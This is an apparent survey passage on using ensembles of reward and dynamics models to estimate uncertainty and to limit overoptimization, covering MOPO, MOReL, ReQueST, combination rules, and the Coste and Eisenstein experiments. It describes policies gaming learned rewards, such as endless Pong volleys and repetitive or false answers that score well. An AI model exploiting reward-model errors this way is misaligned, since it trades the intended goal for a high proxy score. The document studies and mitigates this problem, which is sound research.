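In a test of the method, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters. Adding networks made the combined predictions much less confident for letters, while those for digits stayed confident. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. They all made the same mistake, so measuring their disagreement did little to reveal it.

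Izmailov and colleagues compared ensembles with their computationally intensive samples from the posterior. The ensembles' predictions differed from those of the sampled posterior, but were closer to it than the predictions of standard variational inference, a common approximation that fits a simple distribution to the posterior. The sampled posterior detected unfamiliar inputs well, but generalized surprisingly badly when the test data differed from the training data.

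### Why the networks may fail to disagree

The members of an ensemble agree near the training data because they all have to fit the same answers there. Elsewhere, their predictions depend on how each network happens to generalize, as *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) explains. Different starting weights usually make these predictions differ, although the training loss does not reward disagreement. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that networks with different random starts learn quite different functions, while snapshots from a single training run make similar predictions.

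The members of an ensemble can nearly agree on a reward weight that the data don't determine. Suppose a robot earns a for moving forward and b for staying upright, and in every training clip it does either both or neither. A clip with both is worth 2. The data then determine that a + b = 2 but don't determine a − b. Because the two features always have the same value, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so every member keeps the difference it started with. If the starting weights have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the trained members' values of a have a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.07.

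Now the robot discovers that it can slide forward on its belly. Every ensemble member scores this at about 1. If the designer cared only about staying upright, the behaviour is worth 0, and the error is about 14 times the spread. Starting weights ten times as large would have given a spread of 0.7 instead of about 0.07 from the same evidence. The random starting weights in effect act as the prior, but developers choose them to make training work well and seldom to express a belief about the reward.

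Osband and colleagues' remedy is to choose the prior deliberately. They add a fixed random function to each network's output and train only the network, so that the sum fits the data. In the example, random functions whose weights have a standard deviation of 1 would restore the spread of 0.7, even if the networks themselves started near zero. For linear models with normally distributed noise, they proved that the method draws exact samples from the posterior, provided that each member also trains on a differently perturbed copy of the data. They had in mind problems where a system has not yet seen any reward. An ordinary ensemble may then learn to predict zero everywhere, so its members agree even about places the system has never visited.

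*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (Fortuin, 2021) describes a related failure in which independently trained members collapse towards the same function and adding more of them brings little benefit. The paper adds a training term that pushes the members apart. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) says plain ensembles are still among the most widely used methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, but repeats the warning that they can underestimate it.

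### Choosing which behaviour to ask about

In deep reinforcement learning from human comparisons, researchers first used disagreement between reward models to choose which questions to ask people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using rewards learned from people's choices between short video clips. They usually trained three reward predictors, each on a bootstrap sample of the comparisons. They normalized each predictor's scores separately, so that one with widely spread scores would not dominate, and trained the policy on the average.

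To choose the next comparisons, the algorithm drew ten times as many pairs of clips as people would see. Each predictor predicted which clip a person would prefer, and the algorithm kept the pairs on which these predictions had the highest variance. If all three predictors gave even odds on a pair, the variance was zero and the algorithm skipped the pair. This is sensible if the clips really are about equally good, since another label would reveal little.

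Christiano and colleagues tested parts of the method by removing them, using simulated labels (700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game). In some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement gave worse performance than choosing them at random. They called the variance between predictions "a crude approximation" and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the policy. They also tried a single predictor, which had to use random pairs because it had no other predictor to disagree with. The fair test of averaging is therefore to compare this version with an ensemble that also used random pairs. They reported these results only as learning curves and drew no general conclusion about the value of averaging.

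A third test gives better evidence about whether averaging prevents overoptimization. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy performed poorly even though it still trained on the ensemble's average. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless volleys. The predictors had captured only part of the true reward, and averaging them could not recover the missing part.

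*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that reward models did not need the bootstrap either, because different random seeds were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions.

### Penalties in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning used uncertainty to restrain the policy. An offline system learns from a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states, and can't try anything new while it learns. One approach is to train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then train a policy inside it. The policy tends to end up in situations where the model's errors increase its predicted reward, and no new experience corrects those errors. This resembles overoptimization of a reward model.

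Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward for each action a in state s:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u estimates the error in the predicted next state, and λ converts that error into units of reward. If u is never smaller than the true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized return inside the model is never higher than its true return. Yu and colleagues proved that the learned policy π̂ then satisfies, for every other policy π,

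true return of π̂ ≥ true return of π − 2λ · ε(π)

where ε(π) is the discounted total of u that π accumulates inside the model. The factor of 2 arises because the model may undervalue π by up to λε(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. For the policy that produced the log, ε should be small, so the new policy should do at least about as well. It can do better by leaving the log's behaviour wherever the model remains accurate.

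In practice nobody has an error estimate with this guarantee. Yu and colleagues trained seven networks, kept the best five, and let each predict both a mean and a standard deviation for the next state. Their penalty was the largest predicted standard deviation:

u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

This penalty measures the noise that the networks expect, so it can be large even if they all predict the same mean. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee, and they compared it with a penalty on the disagreement between the means. One test used a log from a simulated "half-cheetah" learning to run, with the rewards recalculated to encourage jumping as well. The best behaviour in the log scored 1,809.

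| Penalty | Average score on the jumping task |
|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 4,017 |
| Disagreement between predicted means | 3,577 |
| True error of the dynamics model | 3,819 |
| None | −981 |

Some penalty was clearly necessary here, although the scores without one varied enormously between runs. A penalty based on MOPO's estimate of the error worked as well as one based on the true error, which a real system would not have. The penalty mattered less when the task matched the log. On one running task, the average score was about 6,400 with or without it, though the scores varied much less with it.

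Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, instead draw a sharp line between the known and the unknown. They train four dynamics models from different starting weights and measure the largest gap between any two predictions of the next state:

disc(s, a) = maxᵢⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If the gap exceeds a threshold, the simulated system moves permanently to a halt state, where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With a discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards, these rewards total −κ/(1 − γ), or −100κ when γ is 0.99. The theoretical version sets κ to the largest reward or penalty the environment can give, so the policy treats unfamiliar actions as if they led to the worst possible future.

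Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on D4RL, a standard collection of logged datasets where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Averaged over 12 datasets, MOReL scored 64 and MOPO 37. MOPO did better on all four half-cheetah datasets, and MOReL did better on the other eight, which used robots called Hopper and Walker. These scores don't show whether halting is better than a penalty, because the MOPO scores came from the MOPO paper and the two methods also trained their policies with different algorithms. Yu and colleagues suggest that a penalty has the advantage of letting the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the two ideas as parts that developers can combine.

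The halt state also needs a suitable reward, because its value is a reference point like those in inverse reward design. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MOReL's construction but gives the halt state a reward of 0. A reward of 0 discourages unfamiliar actions if the system can expect positive rewards elsewhere. If every step has a negative reward, though, the system could avoid further penalties by halting.

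MOPO and MOReL deal with uncertainty about what will happen, but not about what people want. As *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, both assume that the reward function is known. If the vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust had a perfect model of its surroundings, neither method would penalise it for ejecting dust and collecting it again. Dynamics are also much easier to check than rewards. A log records what followed each action, so researchers can measure a dynamics model's errors on held-out data. The true reward does not appear in any log, and people can judge only a small part of a system's behaviour.

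### Disagreement about learned rewards

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) applied disagreement between networks to learned rewards. Their method, ReQueST, was meant to let a system learn about dangers before encountering them. They first trained a generative model of the environment that could produce imaginary sequences of states and actions. Their algorithm then searched this model for informative sequences, and a user labelled each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Four networks with different random seeds learned to predict the labels from all the data so far, and the process repeated.

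For some of the questions, the algorithm looked for the sequence with the greatest disagreement, averaged over its steps:

disagreement at a step = (1/4) · Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here pᵢ is network i's probability distribution over the three labels, and p̄ is the average of the four distributions. The measure is zero whenever the networks give the same probabilities, even if each network gives all three labels equal probability. Some other questions showed the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to expose rewards that the system could exploit. Others showed the behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect more examples of danger. The remaining questions showed behaviour unlike any that the user had already labelled. Reddy and colleagues included these because neural networks' uncertainty estimates are often inaccurate, especially early in training.

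One test of ReQueST used a small map with a goal and a trap. During training, the system started in the lower left corner and rarely came near the trap in the upper right. In the test, it started in the upper right corner and had to go round the trap. With ReQueST, the reward model recognized every unsafe state and the system never fell into the trap. The comparison methods collected feedback only on behaviour that occurred in the training environment. Their reward models recognized none of the unsafe states, and their systems failed 75% of the time.

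Searching for high predicted reward exposed an error that resembles overoptimization. The initial demonstrations showed the system moving up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model predicted high reward for continuing in that direction past the goal. The first high-reward questions therefore came from the upper right corner of the map. The user labeled these "neutral", which corrected the model before the system acted on the error.

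Removing the questions based on disagreement made learning worse in the map and digit-recognition tasks. In a car-racing game, removing the questions about low-reward behaviour did the most damage. When Reddy and colleagues evaluated the map and digit tasks in the training environment instead of the test environment, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes did worse. Its advantage in those two tasks came from questions about situations absent from training. In the car-racing game, training and testing began from the same situations and ReQueST still did better, mostly because the comparison methods' questions covered less varied behaviour and rarely included unsafe states.

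These experiments used simulated users, but *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used data only from human contractors. The system had to collect objects in a three-dimensional world, and it behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning.

ReQueST's questions can cover a danger only if its generative model can produce it. On the map, the questions could include any position, even those inside the trap. In the digit task, the generative model had been trained on images of all ten digits, although the training environment contained only five. A model trained on nothing like the lava in Lavaland could probably not have produced it for a question. The finished system also had no protection against dangers that the questions missed, because it maximized the ensemble's average reward without penalizing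 disagreement.

### What changed after inverse reward design

Inverse reward design models how the designer chose her reward, and none of these methods has an equivalent. Christiano and colleagues model only how a person chooses between two clips, and ReQueST treats the user's labels as correct. The difference matters when a label is a careless guess, like Alice's value of 0 for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot ignores that value because no route in training crossed lava. If an ensemble were trained to reproduce Alice's reward, including her value for lava, its members would all predict 0 for lava, so a penalty for disagreement would not keep the robot out of it.

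Comparisons avoid this mistake because people judge only behaviour they see. But for behaviour that nobody has judged, the ensemble has no equivalent of the stated prior in inverse reward design, which kept lava equally likely to be harmful, neutral or valuable. The range of rewards that the networks predict depends on their starting weights and on how they generalize, and may not include the true reward.

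In exchange, ensembles let researchers work with much more complex rewards. Inverse reward design struggled even on a grid when the written reward depended on a classifier. Christiano and colleagues' predictors worked directly from the images of Atari games, and ReQueST learned to judge driving from images of a racing track. Training an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one, however complicated the reward, and the networks can train in parallel.

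## How are several reward models combined into one training signal?

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both need a single score for each response. An ensemble of five reward models produces five, so developers need a rule for combining them. The rule determines how heavily disagreement among the models counts against a response. It can help only if the models disagree where the training data don't settle the answer, and whether they do depends on how developers build them.

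### Making the members differ

A reward model for text usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, then fine-tune the network on comparisons. Only this new layer starts with random weights, whereas every layer did in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' networks. The other layers are copied from the pretrained model.

Coste and colleagues used the simplest method, training five reward models on the same data and changing only the random seed. The seed sets the final layer's starting weights and the order of the examples.

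Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, combined random final layers with a version of the bootstrap. For each member, they gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability and kept that weight throughout training, so each member learned from about half the data. In a test with their smallest model, disagreement among members tended to track the ensemble's errors slightly better with the bootstrap, but the difference was within the margin of error. They suspected that the members were too alike because all came from one pretrained model.

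In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues followed up this suspicion by varying the pretraining. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using a different seed each time to set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" has five members from different pretraining runs, while a "finetune ensemble" has five from the same run.

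The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest averaged 71.4% when judging summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor predictor of which responses a reward model will select.

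Pretraining a model five times takes a lot of compute, so some developers train only small additions to one shared network. *RewardUQ* describes a loss term that keeps these additions from becoming alike by holding each one near its own random starting weights. The term has much the same purpose as Osband and colleagues' fixed random functions, because it makes the starting weights matter most where the data don't determine the answer.

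### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose five members of an ensemble score two responses to the same prompt. Response A receives 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. Response B receives 4, 4, 4, 4 and −2. Each response's scores have mean μ, variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean) and standard deviation σ.

| Rule | Combined score | Response A | Response B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
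| Mean | μ | 2.00 | 2.80 | B |
| Median | middle score | 2.00 | 4.00 | B |
| Worst-case optimization | minimum | 1.90 | −2.00 | A |
| Uncertainty-weighted optimization, λ = 0.5 | μ − λσ² | 2.00 | −0.08 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | μ − σ | 1.94 | 0.40 | A |

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation.

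The scores alone don't show which choice is right, because the fifth member may be the only one to detect a fault in B or the only one that is wrong. Coste and colleagues argue for the minimum because it can't overestimate the true reward as long as at least one member doesn't. But a single member that wrongly gives good responses low scores can cause them to be rejected. The median is robust to both kinds of error, because even if two of the five scores are wildly wrong, it stays within the range of the other three. For the same reason, a single low score has little effect on the median even when that score is correct.

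The minimum also becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten about 1.5. With five members, taking the minimum is usually about as strict as subtracting one standard deviation from the mean, but much stricter when one score is far below the rest, as with B.

The designer sets the strictness of the variance penalty through λ. In the example, A overtakes B once λ exceeds about 0.14. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked well, and used 0.5 for their main best-of-n results. But the right λ depends on the scale of the scores, because variance is in squared units. If every score in the example were a quarter as large, the means would shrink to a quarter and the variances to a sixteenth, and with λ = 0.5 response B would win by 0.52 to 0.50.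 A value tuned on one ensemble may be wrong for another whose scores are more spread out. Subtracting the standard deviation instead avoids this problem.

Both penalties can also lower a response's combined score when one member scores it unusually high. A response with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 has a mean of 3, a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so either penalty reduces its combined score to 1. A response that all five members score at 2 keeps a combined score of 2 and ranks higher, even though every member scores the first response at least as high.

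### Why the scores need a common zero

Because comparisons don't fix a reward model's zero point, each member of an ensemble can add a different constant C(x) to all its scores for prompt x. This constant does no harm with a single reward model, but in an ensemble it can change which response scores highest.

Suppose the fifth member's constant for this prompt is higher by 7, so that it scores A at 9 and B at 5. It still scores A higher by 4, the other four still score B higher, and the means still differ by 0.8. But the apparent disagreement has moved from B to A. The minimum is now 4 for B and 1.9 for A, so worst-case optimization switches to B. The variance penalty also switches the choice to B, which scores 4.12 against −0.52 for A.

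This change doesn't affect which response the median favors, but others can. If two of the first four members add 10 to their scores and the other two subtract 10, the fifth member's original score becomes the median for both responses, and A wins by 2 to −2. Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and the minimum "meaningless" when members' scores include different constants.

The constants distort the variance by interacting with the members' real disagreements. Here, the member with the high constant also scores B low, so the two effects nearly cancel and B's variance falls from 5.76 to 0.16. Without this interaction, the constants would add 7.84 to the variance of every response to the prompt, and an equal penalty would not change which response is chosen. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the related point that, under a fixed combination rule, the part of the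 combined error that matters is the part that differs between responses.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much of the spread in practice comes from differences in level. They trained ten reward models in the same way, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20, and applied them to test prompts that each had an accepted and a rejected response. For each prompt they calculated the variance across the ten models, both of the accepted response's score and of its lead over the rejected one. The averages were:

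| Test set | Variance of the accepted response's score | Variance of its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the models' errors on the two responses were unrelated and about equally large, the difference between the two scores would have twice the variance of a single score. For reasoning, it had about a fiftieth as much. Nearly all the apparent uncertainty was about the overall level of the scores, which comparisons can't determine, and hardly any was about which response was better. In chat, much more of the disagreement was about which response was better.

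Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the constants during training by adding a centring term. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss becomes

−log P(y⁺ over y⁻) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

where η is a small positive number. The first part depends only on the difference between the two scores and the second only on their sum, so the term can pull each pair towards zero with little effect on the predicted choices. (*Helping or Herding?* prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, where it would need a minus sign to have this effect.) *RewardUQ* uses the same term and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook, because the constants can otherwise inflate the standard deviation. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need it because the labels fix the level.

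Centring is also a choice of reference point, like those that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared for their cautious robot. The term makes every member give a typical training response a score near zero, which resembles the reference that worked best in Lavaland, the robot's behaviour in training. The choice still affects the result:

- If each member's scores are measured from its score for A, the members agree perfectly about A and all their disagreement counts against B. The minimum and both penalties choose A.
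- If they are measured from B, the disagreement counts against A, and every rule in the first table chooses B.
- If they are measured from the midpoint between the two, the variances are equal, so the variance penalty chooses B on its higher mean while the minimum still chooses A.

The comparisons show only that the reward models disagree about the difference in reward between A and B. The choice of reference determines which response is penalized for that disagreement, so the reference should be something the developer would accept as the policy's fallback.

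Developers can also subtract a reference value after training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this for language models trained directly on preferences. Each such model implies a reward, β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), which is again known only up to a constant for each prompt. Before taking the minimum across members, the method subtracts from each member's implied reward its average for responses to the same prompt, using data that member was not trained on.

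*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) combines reward models for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response can score high on one quality and low on another without either score being wrong. A response counts as good on a quality if people would prefer it to a reference response, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability pᵢ of this. The combined score is the sum of log pᵢ over the qualities. If the judgements are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every quality.

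Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two qualities, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the ordinary reward scores gives a tie, because the second response's high score makes up for its low one. Wang and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities, which gives the first response an 81% chance of being good on both qualities and the second only 45%. Their reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal, and for helpfulness it was a reward that about 85% of the starting model's own responses fail to reach. The rule suits an ensemble less well, because five models trained to judge the same quality on the same data are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities would count much the same evidence five times.

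Banerjee and colleagues propose dividing by the variance instead of subtracting it:

S(x, y) = (r(x, y) − c(x)) / σ²(x, y)

Here c(x) is the average reward for the prompt, with less weight on uncertain responses. The aim is to minimize the chance that training leaves the policy worse than when it started. If A and B are the only responses and their rewards are the means from the first table, B stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.28. A penalty can make an uncertain response score below a mediocre one, whereas division only weakens the incentive to move towards the uncertain response.

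### A formula that covers three of the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who reweights the possible rewards to make a response look as bad as possible, but pays a charge for departing from the original weights. For an ensemble of K members with equal weights p = 1/K, the adversary chooses new weights q to minimize

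Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ + β · KL(q ‖ p)

To solve this, let C be the average of exp(−rᵢ/β) over the members, and define the weights q*ᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/β) / (K·C), which add up to one. Taking logarithms gives rᵢ = −β log(K·q*ᵢ) − β log C. Substituting this for rᵢ turns the adversary's total into

−β log C + β · KL(q ‖ q*)

The divergence is smallest, at zero, when q = q*, so the adversary chooses those weights. The combined reward is what remains:

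r̃ = −β log C = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

When β is large, departing from equal weights is expensive. Each exp(−rᵢ/β) is then close to 1 − rᵢ/β, and r̃ tends to the mean. When β is small, the lowest score dominates the average and r̃ tends to the minimum. If the rewards are normally distributed, E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is uncertainty-weighted optimization with λ = 1/(2β). Neither the median nor the mean minus the standard deviation is a case of the formula.

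For the two responses in the example, with their original scores, it gives:

| β | A | B | B, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | −1.84 | −26.00 |

The choice changes from B to A when β falls below about 4.5. At β = 1, the normal approximation gives B a slightly too high value, because the variance doesn't reflect that the one unusual score is low. At β = 0.1, it gives B a value of −26, although no member scored B below −2. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the members could produce such a value.

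They suggest using the same β here as in the policy's KL penalty, so that λ is no longer a separate setting, though they acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal. With a single reward model, the optimal policy multiplies a response's starting probability by exp(r/β). With r̃, it multiplies by the harmonic mean of the factors that the members would give, and with the average score, by their geometric mean. At β = 1, four members would multiply B's probability by about 55 and the fifth by 0.14. The geometric mean of these factors is 16 and the harmonic mean is 0.67, while A's factor is about 7.4 under either method. When β is shared, a weaker KL penalty lets the policy move further and also brings the combined reward closer to the worst case.

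Hahami and colleagues also derive the mirror image of this formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging over the uncertain reward. This version corresponds to the arithmetic mean of the factors, about 44 for B, and makes uncertain responses more attractive. The cautious formula therefore doesn't show that caution is right, and choosing between the two requires other grounds, such as evidence that reward models tend to overrate the responses that optimization finds. The scores also still need centring. With 7 added to the fifth member's scores and β = 1, the cautious formula gives B about 4.1 and A about 2.2.

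These quantities are also hard to estimate from a handful of scores. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for five. If the true variance is 4, estimates between about 1 and 7 are common, and reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 members. The penalized score also depends on how variance is calculated. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared distances from the mean by K, while Hahami and colleagues divide it by K − 1. Switching from K to K − 1 would lower B's penalized score from −0.08 to −0.80 at the same λ.

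Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because statistics beyond the variance are even harder to estimate. Applying the exact formula to a few scores makes the combined reward too high on average, since a small sample often misses the low values that matter most. Best-of-n can make such errors worse, because choosing among thousands of responses favours those whose five scores happen to be close together as well as high.

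## Do ensembles of reward models stop overoptimization?

Two studies from 2023 tested this on language models and reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles with a pessimistic rule almost eliminate overoptimization under best-of-n, and that combining them with a small KL penalty prevents it in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it, because the policy still exploits errors that all the members share. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, and few experiments since have tested full ensembles on larger ones.

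### Ensembles against a gold model

Coste and colleagues applied the gold-model method to openly available models. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of language models built for research. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and had been trained on human preferences. It labelled pairs of responses that the starting policy gave to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on these labels. In some experiments, they first flipped a quarter of the labels. All five members of an ensemble learned from the same labels, including any flipped ones.

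For best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. With reward models of 44 million parameters and noisy labels, choosing the response by the average of the five scores still led to overoptimization, but choosing by the minimum or with the variance penalty did not. At the largest n, all three rules beat the typical single reward model. The ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

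Noisy labels test ensembles more informatively than clean ones. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe under best-of-n sampling, so an ensemble had less of it to prevent.

The percentages are also hard to interpret, because a percentage gain in reward depends on where the reward's zero lies. Win rates don't have this problem. In the noisy case with the 75% gain, the gold model preferred the ensemble's choice to a single reward model's choice on about 58% of prompts. For the other two sizes of reward model, again with noisy labels, the win rates against single reward models were:

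| Optimization method | Size of each reward model | Average of five | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

A rate of 50% would mean no advantage. Under best-of-n, averaging alone accounts for at least two thirds of the ensemble's advantage. In reinforcement learning, it accounts for less than half, and for almost none with the smallest reward models. One possible reason is that best-of-n can only choose among responses the starting policy produces, while reinforcement learning can move the policy towards responses it would almost never have produced. On those responses, one reward model's error may be large enough to dominate the average.

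The reinforcement learning experiments used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. With a KL penalty of weight 0.01, both rules prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that it missed much of the possible gain. With noisy labels, the average of five reward models did best with a weight of 0.1. The pessimistic rules allowed a much weaker KL penalty, and the policy could move further before its gold score fell.

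Most of these runs lasted 3,000 steps, so the policies might have started to overoptimize later. Coste and colleagues checked this by extending one set of runs with noisy labels and the small KL penalty to 10,000 steps. The ensembles' gold scores stayed stable.

They also measured how the members' disagreement changed during training. When the policy optimized the average score, the variance among the members nearly tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. This fits the theory that optimization finds responses where the members disagree and that the penalty steers the policy away from them. But the penalty acts directly on the variance, so low variance isn't evidence of low error. The evidence that the policy improved comes from the gold scores.

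Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while adding a fifth helped little. The ensembles kept their advantage with larger reward models, with more training data, and when the experimenters flipped 35% of the labels instead of 25%. A developer could not easily have got the same benefit by finding the best single reward model. Among the five 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the worst loss on held-out comparisons did not lead to overoptimization, while others with better losses did.

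Coste and colleagues print sample answers that give some idea of what the ensembles fixed. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained by reinforcement learning against a single reward model named the right airport and then called it a major hub in one sentence after another. With the variance penalty, the answer was about half as long and less repetitive, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles to the south, so the repetitive answer's figure of 10 miles was much closer. Reward models of 44 million parameters probably contain little information about geography, so the false distance would not have made their scores diverge.

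### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human labels instead of a gold model's choices. For two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, the reward models learned from people's comparisons. For the third, summarizing news articles without adding false claims, they learned to judge whether one text follows from another. Each task and reward model size had 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs. The policies were a T5 model with 770 million parameters for the summaries and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for the conversations.

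Training on human labels is more realistic, but it leaves no gold model to score the finished policies. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used two automatic evaluators: a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human labels, and a large version of PaLM 2 that was not trained on those labels and was prompted to pick the better of two responses. They sampled eight verdicts from PaLM 2 for each ordering of the responses and took the majority, so that a bias toward the first response would not decide the result. Because this took a lot of computation, they used PaLM 2 only for policies trained with the largest reward models.

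Before testing ensembles, the study measured how much a reward model overrates the responses it selects. For Reddit summaries, using a reward model of 3 billion parameters to pick the best of 64 responses raised that model's average score by 2.21. The gain was 1.96, about a tenth smaller, when measured by other reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68, about a quarter smaller, when measured by models from different runs. Even 1.68 may be too high, since all these models learned from the same comparisons.

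Ensembles recovered some of this loss. The table shows the share of prompts on which the larger T5 evaluator preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy. The ensembles use the average of their members' scores, and n is 64 for summaries and 32 for conversations.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
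| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Conversations | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Conversations | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Conversations | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

With the largest reward models, the pretrain ensemble cut the share of summaries that lost to the starting policy's by about a third, from 14.7% to 10%. The fine-tune ensemble cut it by only about a seventh.

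The table also allows a rough comparison between adding members and enlarging a single model. On summaries, five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters did about as well as one model of 3 billion. But five models of 220 million did clearly worse than one of 770 million, although together they had more parameters. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do as well or better with a single larger reward model, if a larger pretrained model is available.

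Pessimistic rules added little here. With the largest pretrain ensemble, the win rate on summaries was 90.0% for the average, 89.5% for the mean minus the standard deviation, and 88.3% for the minimum. Pessimistic rules did slightly better than the average only with the smallest reward models on summaries.

### What survived in reinforcement learning

The results were less favourable in reinforcement learning, which moved the policies much further from their starting point than best-of-n did. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each weight on the KL penalty. The table shows the larger T5 evaluator's average scores for the conversation task with the smallest reward models. The ensembles again use the average of their members' rewards.

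| Weight on the KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The policy can move further with each row down the table. With a single reward model, the score was already past its peak at a weight of 0.05. The pretrain ensemble's score was still improving at that weight but fell at 0.025. Ensembles delayed overoptimization and made it milder. Subtracting the standard deviation did not reliably help. At a weight of 0.025, it raised the fine-tune ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64.

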